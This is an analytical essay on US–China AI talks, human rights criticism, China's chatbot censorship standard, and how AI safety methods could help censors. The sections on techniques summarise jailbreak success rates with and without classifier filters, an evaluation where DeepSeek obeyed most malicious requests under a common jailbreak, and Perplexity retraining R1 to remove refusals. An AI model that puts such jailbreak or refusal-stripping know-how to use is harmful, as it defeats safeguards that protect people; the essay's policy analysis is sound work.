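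After a summit, each government's officials choose what goes into its published account. Biden's White House issued readouts, which describe the conversation. Trump's has relied more on fact sheets, which mostly list what the two sides agreed to do. Beijing publishes a readout every time. The table uses these official texts, with two exceptions on the American side. For Washington it relies on Yonhap's detailed account of the fact sheet, and for Shenzhen it relies on television interviews.

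| Summit | US account: AI | US account: human rights | Chinese account: AI | Chinese account: human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Yes: "address the risks of advanced AI systems" | Yes: "abuses, including in Xinjiang, Tibet, and Hong Kong" | Yes: "China-U.S. government talks on AI" | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Yes: "improve AI safety and international cooperation" | In general: "the responsibility of all nations to respect their human rights commitments" | Yes: "promote AI for good and for all" | Yes, as a red line that "must not be challenged" |
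| Busan, October 2025 | No | No | Yes: one of several areas with "good potential" for joint work | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | Yes: "exchange views on risks and benefits" | No | Yes: "maintain human control over AI technologies" | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes, in interviews: human involvement in military decisions | No comparable text | Yes: "guard against safety risks" | No |

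The sharpest American criticism came at the meeting that launched the AI talks. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), Biden agreed to the talks and raised human rights abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. He had raised the same three places with Xi in Bali a year earlier, so agreeing to discuss AI did not soften his criticism.

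The Lima meeting fits the suspicion better, because by then the AI talks had begun and Biden no longer named places such as Xinjiang. He still raised other complaints. According to the White House, he expressed deep concern about Chinese support for Russia's arms industry and about cyberattacks on American infrastructure. With only nine weeks left in office, he could achieve little by naming Xinjiang, but the same was true of his complaints about Russia. His departure therefore doesn't fully explain why he reduced his comments on human rights to a statement of principle.

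Xi was more direct. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both texts. In the Chinese one, Xi lists "democracy and human rights" as one of four red lines, along with Taiwan, China's political system and its right to development. He praises cooperation on AI under a separate heading and does not make it conditional on the red lines. Still, American officials could read a demand for silence and an offer of cooperation within a few lines of each other.

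Chinese government accounts are poor evidence of what an American president said at a meeting. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), omits Biden's complaint about Xinjiang but includes his assurance that the United States does not seek to change China's system.

The American fact sheets also call for some caution, because they list what was agreed and a complaint would not belong on that list. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), issued after the Busan meeting, is almost entirely about tariffs, minerals, fentanyl and farm goods, so a sentence about Tibet would have looked odd there. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), issued after the Beijing visit, also records common positions on Iran and North Korea. The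 White House also published an ordinary readout during that visit. The parts that Fox News quotes cover business, fentanyl and farm purchases, and IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026) reports that neither government's statements mentioned human rights.

Two governments can discuss a subject without either mentioning it in its readout. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that the two sides lightly discussed AI and cyber issues in Beijing, though neither readout mentioned technology. The table therefore measures only public criticism. Raising a case privately may help one prisoner, but it doesn't damage Beijing's reputation or give other governments an example to follow.

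The White House slightly changed its description of the relationship when the two governments agreed to set up their AI dialogue. After the Beijing talks, it said the relationship rested on "fairness and reciprocity". After the Washington talks, where the dialogue was set up, it said "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats commonly use "respect" to mean leaving each other's political systems alone, so Beijing may see the added word as a promise to do so. But Biden's readouts also called on countries to treat each other with respect, and he raised Xinjiang in the same document. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), the full Chinese text from the Washington talks, moves from AI to Taiwan without mentioning human rights.

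### Reports, sanctions and broadcasts

Presidential statements are only a small part of how the US government opposes repression. Every year the State Department reports on human rights in nearly every country. Antony Blinken released the April 2024 edition just before flying to Beijing, about three weeks before the Geneva talks on AI. It repeated the American finding of genocide in Xinjiang.

The August 2025 edition was much shorter and dropped whole subjects, such as restrictions on peaceful assembly, for all countries, but its China chapter still included the genocide finding. Radio Free Asia's *As Xi lands in Washington, Uyghurs and Tibetans press Trump* (2026) confirms that the finding, made at the end of Trump's first term, remains in place in his second. If the administration's main aim were to please Beijing, it would presumably have dropped the finding first.

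The first AI talks and agreements did not stop US sanctions. On 8 December 2023, just over three weeks after the Woodside summit, the Treasury sanctioned two Chinese officials over Xinjiang. On 10 December 2024, about as long after the Lima summit, the Commerce Department put Uniview, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, on the Entity List for enabling surveillance of Uyghurs and others. The summits probably did not determine these dates, because Washington often announces such measures around Human Rights Day, 10 December.

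Trump's officials kept this up at first. In March 2025 they sanctioned six Chinese and Hong Kong officials over the loss of Hong Kong's autonomy and the pursuit of its exiles. They also restricted visas for officials who keep foreigners out of Tibet. That August the Department of Homeland Security added steel, copper and lithium to its list of goods to check first for Uyghur forced labour. These steps came before the trade truce of October 2025. After the truce, the White House began screening measures that might upset Beijing, according to the Financial Times' sources.

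Export rules on surveillance equipment had been weak for much longer. In 2025 the Associated Press found that American technology companies had sold equipment and software to Chinese police for decades, and that administrations of both parties had allowed or even helped the sales. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, the Commerce Department proposed controls on some facial-recognition systems and on exports to foreign security services that abuse human rights. Biden left office before the department finalized the rules. The AI dialogue may have contributed to the delay, but industry lobbying and the end of his term are enough to explain it.

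At China's review before the UN Human Rights Council in January 2024, American diplomats condemned what Washington calls genocide. Trump ordered the United States out of the council in February 2025. The United States did not attend its own review that November, so China and every other country could not question American officials there. Washington had announced in August, before the truce with Beijing, that it would not attend.

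Funding for human rights work also fell early. In *Statement of Yaqiu Wang*, Wang (2026) testified in September that Freedom House, a rights group that relied heavily on government grants, had lost more than 80% of its programmes since Trump took office. Congress preserved some funding for 2026, but there is less monitoring of disappearances and less emergency help for activists. Wang described a Chinese journalist in Thailand whom she and her Freedom House colleagues had helped apply for resettlement. The programme closed when the money stopped, and he now risks deportation to China.

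The Trump administration cancelled Radio Free Asia's grant in March 2025, as part of an attack on government-funded broadcasting that also hit Voice of America and stations aimed at Europe and the Middle East. Radio Free Asia stopped producing news on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan, but the timing is misleading because the grant was cancelled months before the meeting. The broadcaster was publishing again by September 2026, when it covered Xi's arrival in Washington and the protesters who unfurled a "Free Tibet" banner near the Capitol.

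### Beijing's criticism of the United States

China's State Council, its cabinet, responds to the State Department's human rights report with its own report on violations in the United States. It covers subjects such as gun violence, racism, money in elections and the treatment of migrants. The report on 2023 came out on 29 May 2024, fifteen days after Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The next report came out on 17 August 2025, five days after the State Department's.

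Neither government kept quiet during the first AI talks, and Beijing was still answering criticism with criticism of its own in the summer of 2025. The August report came before the October truce, so it cannot show whether Beijing has held back since. The lack of criticism of the United States in China's 2026 summit readouts cannot show this either, because the Woodside readout also contained none, at a time when Chinese officials routinely denounced American racism elsewhere.

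Beijing has been flexible about a critic it needs to deal with. It sanctioned Marco Rubio, then a senator, for condemning China's human rights abuses. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reports that in May 2026 he got a red-carpet welcome as secretary of state while the sanctions remained in place. His criticism did not block his access once he held an important office, though his example would not reassure a junior official or a professor.

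### The prisoners whose cases Americans raised

Congress has continued to speak out. Days before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, the Senate and the House both adopted non-binding resolutions urging him to seek the release of six people held in China. One was Gulshan Abbas, a retired Uyghur doctor. Police detained her in September 2018, six days after her sister Rushan criticised the camps in Xinjiang at an event in Washington. A court later sentenced Gulshan to 20 years in prison.

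Rushan Abbas had asked Trump to demand in person that Xi return her sister. Neither government indicated that he did, and IANS, relaying an article in The Diplomat, reports no immediate progress. Several Uyghurs told the magazine that they had lost confidence in lobbying Washington. Sophie Richardson, a former China director at Human Rights Watch, urged members of Congress to skip the ceremonies during Xi's September visit.

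Beijing hosted Trump and discussed an AI protocol with his officials despite the congressional resolutions. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to criticism from a president, because Chinese officials know that Congress speaks for itself. But it does suggest that a president need not silence Congress to protect the AI talks.

Trump has himself raised at least one case, that of Jimmy Lai. Lai, a British citizen, founded Apple Daily, a pro-democracy Hong Kong newspaper that the authorities forced to close in 2021. In December 2025, after a Hong Kong court convicted Lai of national security offences, Trump said he had asked Xi to consider releasing him. Press reports placed that conversation in Busan, but neither the American fact sheet nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025) mentions Lai. Rubio publicly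 condemned the verdict, two months into the trade truce. In February 2026 the court sentenced Lai, who was 78, to 20 years in prison.

In October 2025, police detained Ezra Jin, the lead pastor of Zion Church, a Protestant congregation in Beijing that operates without state approval. Rubio protested within days, less than three weeks before the Busan meeting. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that Trump was optimistic about Jin's release after the Beijing summit. In mid-September, Wang testified that eight members of the church were still in custody.

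She also pointed out that a Hong Kong court had just sentenced Chow Hang-tung to seven years and three months for organising vigils for the victims of Tiananmen. The sentence came about two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, so any concern in Beijing that it would embarrass him there did not delay it.

American prosecutors have also continued to charge people with working secretly for Beijing. In December 2024, a month after Lima, a man pleaded guilty to helping run an undeclared Chinese police station in Manhattan. Axios reports that two days before Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, prosecutors made public a case accusing the mayor of Arcadia, California, of working illegally for Beijing. Such cases challenge repression when the agents spy on or threaten exiles, but not when they only spread propaganda or court local politicians. The charge alone does not show which kind of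 case the mayor's is.

### How far governments usually spare their partners

Governments were lenient toward their friends long before AI talks began. In *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting* (2009), Nancy Qian and David Yanagizawa-Drott compared the State Department's annual human rights reports with Amnesty International's. Researchers had scored both sets on the same five-point scale of political terror, where 5 is worst. If Amnesty's report on a country scored 4 and the State Department's scored 3, the State Department was one point more lenient.

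A gap like that might only mean that Amnesty is harsher on everyone, so the economists compared America's Cold War allies with other countries, before and after the Cold War ended. They found that being allied with the United States significantly improved a country's American reports, relative to Amnesty's, during the Cold War. Their method assumes that Amnesty didn't change how it treated the two groups when the Cold War ended.

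*Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* (2017), a later study by the same economists, examined US allies with seats on the UN Security Council, where most members serve two-year terms. A seat makes an ally more useful to Washington for a short time, usually without changing how it treats its people. The study found that the State Department under-reported abuses by allies while they held seats, and that six national American newspapers also covered those abuses less. If the pattern holds today, a softer official line on China could reduce press coverage too, though reporters now have sources independent of the State Department, such as satellite images and leaked police files.

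In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied tens of thousands of recommendations that governments made on one another's human rights in the UN's periodic reviews. Governments were more lenient toward their strategic partners, even though a government under review was more likely to accept criticism from a partner than similar criticism from a country with weaker ties.

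None of these three studies directly measures the US–China relationship, because China is a rival of the United States, not an ally. They suggest that any real improvement in relations would bring some softening, whether it came from AI, trade or a good personal relationship between the two presidents. On the five-point scale from the Cold War comparison, a State Department chapter that still alleges genocide would hardly score better than before. So far, what presidents say and what Washington funds have changed much more than what US officials formally conclude about Xinjiang.

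### Whether AI explains the silence

The main problem with blaming AI is the order of events. Trump made his main cuts in early 2025, and the AI talks planned for September 2026 were the first under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials could have kept quiet to make future talks more likely, but that would not explain why they also cut programmes for Africa and Latin America.

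In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the Trump administration said it wanted good relations with other countries without imposing democratic change on them. Human Rights Watch's *Responding to Xi and Trump's Illiberal World Order* (2026) predicted that tariffs, AI and Taiwan might all be discussed at the Washington summit, but almost certainly not human rights. The French version, *Réagir face à l'ordre mondial illibéral de Xi et Trump* (2026), accuses both presidents of a dangerous tendency to disregard international human rights norms. On that view, both are indifferent to human rights and need no bargain to stay silent about them.

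Indifference can't be the whole explanation, because Trump does condemn repression in some countries. In January 2026 he threatened to intervene if Iran's government killed protesters, and the strategy that promised to leave other societies alone also criticized European allies for restricting speech. The difference is that China could do the United States more harm in retaliation than Iran or Germany could.

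Beijing's leverage lies mainly in trade. Axios describes China's ban on rare-earth exports during the 2025 trade war as crippling, and adds that Trump could not risk another economic shock in an election year. According to Yonhap, the September fact sheet covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, coal purchases and continuing American worries about rare earths. AI took up a few sentences, and the new dialogue had not yet produced anything whose loss would matter to either side.

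The model of repeated choices shows how little AI might add to a trade truce. Let T be the value of the truce to a government in each period, and suppose that criticism would end both the truce and the AI talks for good. Silence can then last if

d ≥ b/(c + T + V)

With b at 3, c at 4 and V at 2, as before, AI talks alone lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. If the truce is worth 8 (T = 8), it alone lowers the threshold to 0.25, and adding the talks lowers it only to about 0.21. The 8 is invented, like the other values, but the talks make little difference whenever T is large. A government that already has so much to lose will probably stay silent with or without an incident channel.

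American officials have also been willing to offend Beijing over AI itself. In a White House memo in the weeks before the May summit, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Beijing could easily have refused AI talks over the accusation. If the administration were staying silent about Xinjiang to protect those talks, it would have had at least as much reason to withhold the memo.

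AI could help sustain the silence after its original causes have weakened. The incident channel will become more valuable if accidents grow more serious, while American manufacturers are looking for rare earths outside China and may eventually need Beijing less. If the tariff truce collapsed but the AI dialogue survived, the response of American officials would help show why they had been quiet. Renewed criticism over Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong would mean that trade had probably kept them silent. Continued silence would make indifference or AI the likelier explanation, and comparing how the same officials spoke about countries with which Washington had no AI talks would help distinguish between the two.

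## How work on AI safety can serve political control

American officials could keep condemning repression in Xinjiang and still make that repression easier if the AI safety methods they develop with China also prove useful to Chinese censors. Shared language is a related risk, because both governments say they oppose the "misuse" of AI but may mean different things by the word.

### One word for safety and security

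The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (avoiding accidents) and security (protection from attack). Chinese officials also speak of political *anquan*, by which they mean above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Translators have to choose between the English words. The main Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has "security requirements" in its drafters' English title. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly wrote "safety" because they thought the text dealt mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

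The standard adds technical detail to the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the police ministry and six other government bodies. Article 4 tells companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also forbids discrimination and protects privacy and copyright, so a European regulator would recognise much of it.

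The Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory that builds a model without releasing it. This limit makes more sense for a government concerned about what the public reads than for one worried about catastrophic risk, because a model could escape or help someone build a weapon before its release. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

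A company that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must act against the user, for example with a warning or suspension. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. Article 11 forbids companies to pass on users' input "illegally", but a report required by law is legal, so the article does little to protect dissidents. The authorities can block foreign services that break the rules.

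### The tests a chatbot must pass

The national standard began as a technical document from TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, and took effect on 1 November 2025. About 40 organisations drafted it, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and an appendix recommends how many banned keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

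| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | None set | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | None set | 20 |
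| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers, for example in medicine | None set | 20 |

CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* distinguishes two kinds of concern in the earlier technical document, and the distinction also applies to this list. Biased algorithms and leaks of personal data are international concerns, while guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history are specific to a tightly censored internet. The 31 risks do not include loss of human control or help with weapons of mass destruction. Chinese regulators discuss both in the separate AI Safety Governance Framework, which is general guidance and sets no pass marks.

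Assessors test a model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks. They then ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass the test by making its chatbot refuse whenever someone mentions the Party. The chatbot has to reply without harming the national image, so in effect the test rewards official answers as well as silence.

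The rules also cover training data and users. Companies should drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They use keywords and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to screen what users type, and they suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. A model that runs on a user's phone must keep safety logs that it can upload or export.

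It is less certain how strictly officials apply the standard. The 90% rule is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the numbers in the table come from an appendix "for reference". Such standards are also formally voluntary, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies are racing to release models. Still, the standard exists partly to support registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

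The results are visible in Chinese models. In a study published in early 2026, Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused far more often, and the answers they did give were shorter and less accurate. Some of the difference may come from training on internet text that was already censored, rather than from changes the companies made to the models afterwards.

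### What counts as misuse

American officials who complained in Geneva in 2024 about China's "misuse" of AI may have meant surveillance. American companies use the word that way. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI reported banning accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs.

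The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extremist forces" and organised criminals. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's internal affairs, political system or social order. Officials in Xinjiang have counted teaching scripture over the internet as a sign of extremism. By that standard, an exile who used a chatbot to prepare religious lessons in Uyghur would be misusing AI. Although the Initiative also includes respect for people's rights and interests, its wording neither requires this reading nor rules it out.

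At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes this from the Chinese readout, in a passage that defines neither "misuse" nor "abuse". The vagueness does no harm in a speech, but it would matter if Beijing asked Washington to help identify the person behind an account and described that person as an extremist misusing AI. Such a request is easy to imagine because the police partnership that began with fentanyl now includes handing over suspects, though there is no sign that Beijing has made one through the AI dialogue. American officials could refuse more easily if the two sides had agreed on a list of misuses, such as building biological weapons or attacking power grids.

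### Which humans are in control

Xi also said that AI must stay under human control. Roytburg points out that this closely echoed speeches to the UN Security Council the day before. Yoshua Bengio had called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and Pakistan's foreign minister had wanted to keep human judgment. The three could agree partly because Bengio's phrase doesn't specify who "we" are. He was worried about machines that nobody can control, so a database that stays under police control meets his condition, as well as the scientists' red lines.

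Better control of AI systems could make repression easier. Governments that repress people have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom refuse orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Much research on AI safety aims to produce systems that reliably do what their operators intend. If a police ministry operated a perfectly reliable system, it would carry out orders that a person might refuse.

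The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose from the same ambiguity. Both sides wanted humans in control, but they disagreed about whether the military should have the final say alone or share it with the company that built the model.

These concerns don't justify building AI that disobeys people. A dissident would have no reason to expect better treatment from an AI that had escaped its operators, and an accidental war could kill dissidents along with everyone else. But a government can keep AI under human control and still carry out any amount of repression, so promising human control doesn't commit it to treating its prisoners any better.

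### What both governments signed at the United Nations

The United States and China share some language on human rights and AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, and each government co-sponsored the other's. Both resolutions cover only non-military uses of AI, which include ordinary policing.

The UN General Assembly adopted the American-led resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* without a vote on 21 March 2024. Its fifth paragraph calls on all states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. On a plain reading, this covers a police database that flags people for detention because of their religion. But the paragraph names no country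 or technology and creates no body to decide which systems break the rule. Another paragraph encourages states to promote safe AI in line with their "national priorities and circumstances".

The Chinese-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July and is mainly about helping poorer countries build and use AI. It repeats that AI should fully respect human rights, but it has no clause about ceasing to use a system. It copies most of the American-led text's long list of adjectives for trustworthy AI but leaves out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" appears nowhere in it. That may only reflect its narrower subject, and it does reaffirm the American-led resolution as a whole, including the paragraph on ceasing to use abusive systems.

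Although the text was Chinese-led, it doesn't use the word "sovereignty" either, and refers instead to the "needs, policies and priorities" of developing countries. Its more pointed passages concern trade. One calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which fits Beijing's complaints about American chip controls. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the text had more than 140 sponsors. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could support each other's resolutions and still disagree in public, at least about money.

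Beijing uses the language of sovereignty more freely among its partners. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* translates a September 2025 statement by that organization, a ten-member security bloc that includes China, Russia and India. The statement bases one part of the members' AI cooperation on "respecting national sovereignty". The UN resolution omits the phrase, probably because China wanted as many sponsors as possible. If so, American co-sponsorship may have moderated the text a little.

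The clearest statement on surveillance is in the UNESCO recommendation that China accepted in 2021, which rules out mass surveillance and social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour). The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. The recommendation is not binding, and Beijing can say that its cameras in Xinjiang target terrorists rather than the whole population.

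Even so, an American official who wanted to raise the subject could use these texts. The official could ask how the Xinjiang database complies with a paragraph that China co-sponsored, without appealing to any American standard. Beijing would probably respond by asking about the US government's purchases of Americans' location records. Both questions would be fair, and in this case the shared vocabulary would have led to more criticism.

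### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing also has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. According to the official summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, to a "people-centered principle" and to AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not mention human rights, privacy or surveillance.

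The reference to the Charter indirectly includes human rights, because Article 1 lists encouraging respect for them among the UN's purposes. The term "people-centered" adds less, because Chinese officials use it for policies that serve the population's welfare as the Party judges it, and a government can do that without letting people object.

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the organisation's founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, a large democracy. Indonesia, which also has an elected government, signed too. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined them on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Many members want cheap access to AI rather than help with censorship, and RCC's *World Artificial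 Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access among the organisation's aims, along with promoting "safe" AI. If the organisation adopts technical standards for safety, the obvious model will be China's, which treat subversion as a safety risk.

So far this is only a possibility. The organisation is less than five months old, and the United States is not a member. It matters for US–China cooperation because Beijing would find it easier to recommend a standard to the other members if American experts had helped to write it, or had merely praised it.

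### Techniques that help a censor

The technical work itself might help Chinese censors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of joint work: verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. For each area, it considers four dangers: the work might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. It rates verification and protocols as the easiest places to start.

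A security official would recognise all four dangers, but none of them is that a partner will use the results against its own people. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and adding this fifth danger changes the order of preference in places.

Classifiers are the clearest example. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas is trained on examples of forbidden and permitted text, and it works the same way whatever the forbidden subject is. In early 2025 Anthropic described how to build one from a written list of rules. A language model turns the list into many example conversations, which are used to train the filter. In the company's tests, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. Anthropic's rules concerned weapons, but someone else could write a list that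 forbids political topics.

To a Chinese censor, a student who tricks a chatbot into describing the Tiananmen massacre has carried out a jailbreak. Making models more resistant to jailbreaks helps to block that student as well as terrorists. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could safely cooperate on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models. That may be right from a security official's point of view, but the same evaluations could show censors where their filters fail.

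Monitoring users, which the scientists called for in their London statement, can likewise serve both safety and political control. Without it, OpenAI would not have found the user who wanted to track Uyghurs. In China, the same records would show the police who had been asking about Tiananmen. Users' protection depends on who can demand the records and whether a court can refuse, and engineers can't decide either.

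Some researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models altogether. In 2025 a team that included the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model then resisted long attempts to retrain it on that material. This is useful for models that anyone can download, because users can strip out other safeguards. The method might interest a censor for the same reason. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to discuss subjects it had avoided, including Tiananmen. That would have been harder if R1 had never learned the facts.

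The method suits politics less well than biology, though. Virology is covered in a fairly narrow set of technical papers, while the history of the Communist Party appears in novels, court cases and family memoirs. A model that knew nothing about Tiananmen would also be worse at recognising a disguised question about it.

### Techniques that do not

A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus does not help a censor. Neither do most ways of checking how much computing power a country has used to train a model. Electronic locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions are also of no use against dissidents, and Bucknall and colleagues recall that the United States shared the basic design of these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

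A security official and a human rights lawyer would rank tests of models in almost opposite order of preference. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing a model's skill at cyberattacks may require each side to reveal secrets, and they suggest its tendency to produce "false or biased content" as a less sensitive subject. But the two countries' ideas of safety conflict on that subject, because the Chinese standard lists "false and harmful information" as one of the eight risks under socialist core values.

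A joint test for falsehood would require the two governments to agree on the right answers. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. An answer on Taiwan that passed the Chinese test could therefore fail the American one. Washington also sets political conditions on the models it buys. A July 2025 order from Trump requires them to be free of what the order calls ideological bias, but it does not stop companies from selling other models to the public. The two governments could still test jointly for errors in medicine or engineering, where neither country's image is at stake.

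Incident reports are among the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour, though they warn that protocols are more open to politics than the other three areas. Such reports seem harmless to dissidents if both governments define an incident by the damage done. A report could also describe what a system did without naming its users. But under the Chinese standard, a chatbot that argues for Taiwan's independence has failed on safety. If the two governments defined an incident as any serious failure under either country's rules, American companies could have to report political speech to Beijing.

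Verification is mostly safe for the same reason. One exception, which Bucknall and colleagues include among their methods, is marking AI-generated images and video so that viewers can tell where they came from. Since September 2025 China has required companies to put hidden labels in such files, with a code for the company and a number for the item. The labels help expose dangerous fakes, but they could also help police trace a satirical cartoon to the account that made it.

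### Whether China needs the help

China needs little American help to censor chatbots. Before the incident channel existed, it had already written keyword lists, classifiers, refusal tests and user monitoring into a national standard, and its companies were building models that passed. Anthropic has also published a description of its filter, which Chinese engineers can read. If joint work produces only papers that American researchers would have published anyway, it adds nothing to what censors can learn.

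Chinese companies knew how to build safeguards, but users could still get round them. An American evaluation in September 2025 found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Joint work on resistance to jailbreaks might do more than almost any other project to keep weapons instructions from terrorists, but it would also close the loopholes that let Chinese users reach forbidden subjects. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap with American models may now be smaller, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm of joint work.

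The reply also does not address American approval. Chinese regulators can call subversion a safety risk without an American signature, but a signature would help them present their rules as ordinary international practice. The two UN resolutions show that American negotiators can agree on a text with China without endorsing such rules.

Under Bessent's plan, the two sides would exchange their best methods of testing advanced models. Chinese censors would gain little from tests for skill with weapons, for hacking and for attempts to escape human control. They would gain more from tests of how well a filter resists its own users, particularly if American companies shared unpublished tricks they have found for getting past filters.

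## Whether tolerance extends to client states

Chinese and American companies sell AI and surveillance equipment to other governments, including some that depend on Beijing or Washington for protection. If the two powers tolerated repression by each other's clients, Washington would stop criticising and sanctioning governments close to Beijing, and would stop helping their opponents. Beijing would do the same for governments close to Washington. Each would keep supplying its own clients with the equipment they use to control their populations.

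If cooperation on AI safety leads the United States and China to tolerate repression by client states, each should go quiet about abuses by the other's clients, which it has less reason to overlook. Silence about its own clients' abuses is not enough evidence, because great powers overlooked those long before AI.

### Surveillance and filtering from China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), who also measured the effect of facial recognition on Chinese protests, traced its sale abroad in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They used company announcements and press reports to list 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made the most deals (250), followed by American companies (215). Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and American companies sold to 57.

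Their customers differ more than these totals suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 45% of Chinese deals but 23% of American ones. China might sell more of everything to such countries, so the 2025 version compares surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robots. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. Accounting for Chinese aid barely changed the figure. The estimate for American exports was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a modest lean either way.

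Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but not more of the other technologies. This suggests they wanted it to control protest. However, the study counts deals rather than arrests, and the deals range from a camera network for a capital city to security equipment for a bridge.

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company co-founded by an architect of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet, sells similar technology abroad. In a September 2025 leak, the digital security research group InterSecLab found the company's contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth country it could not identify.

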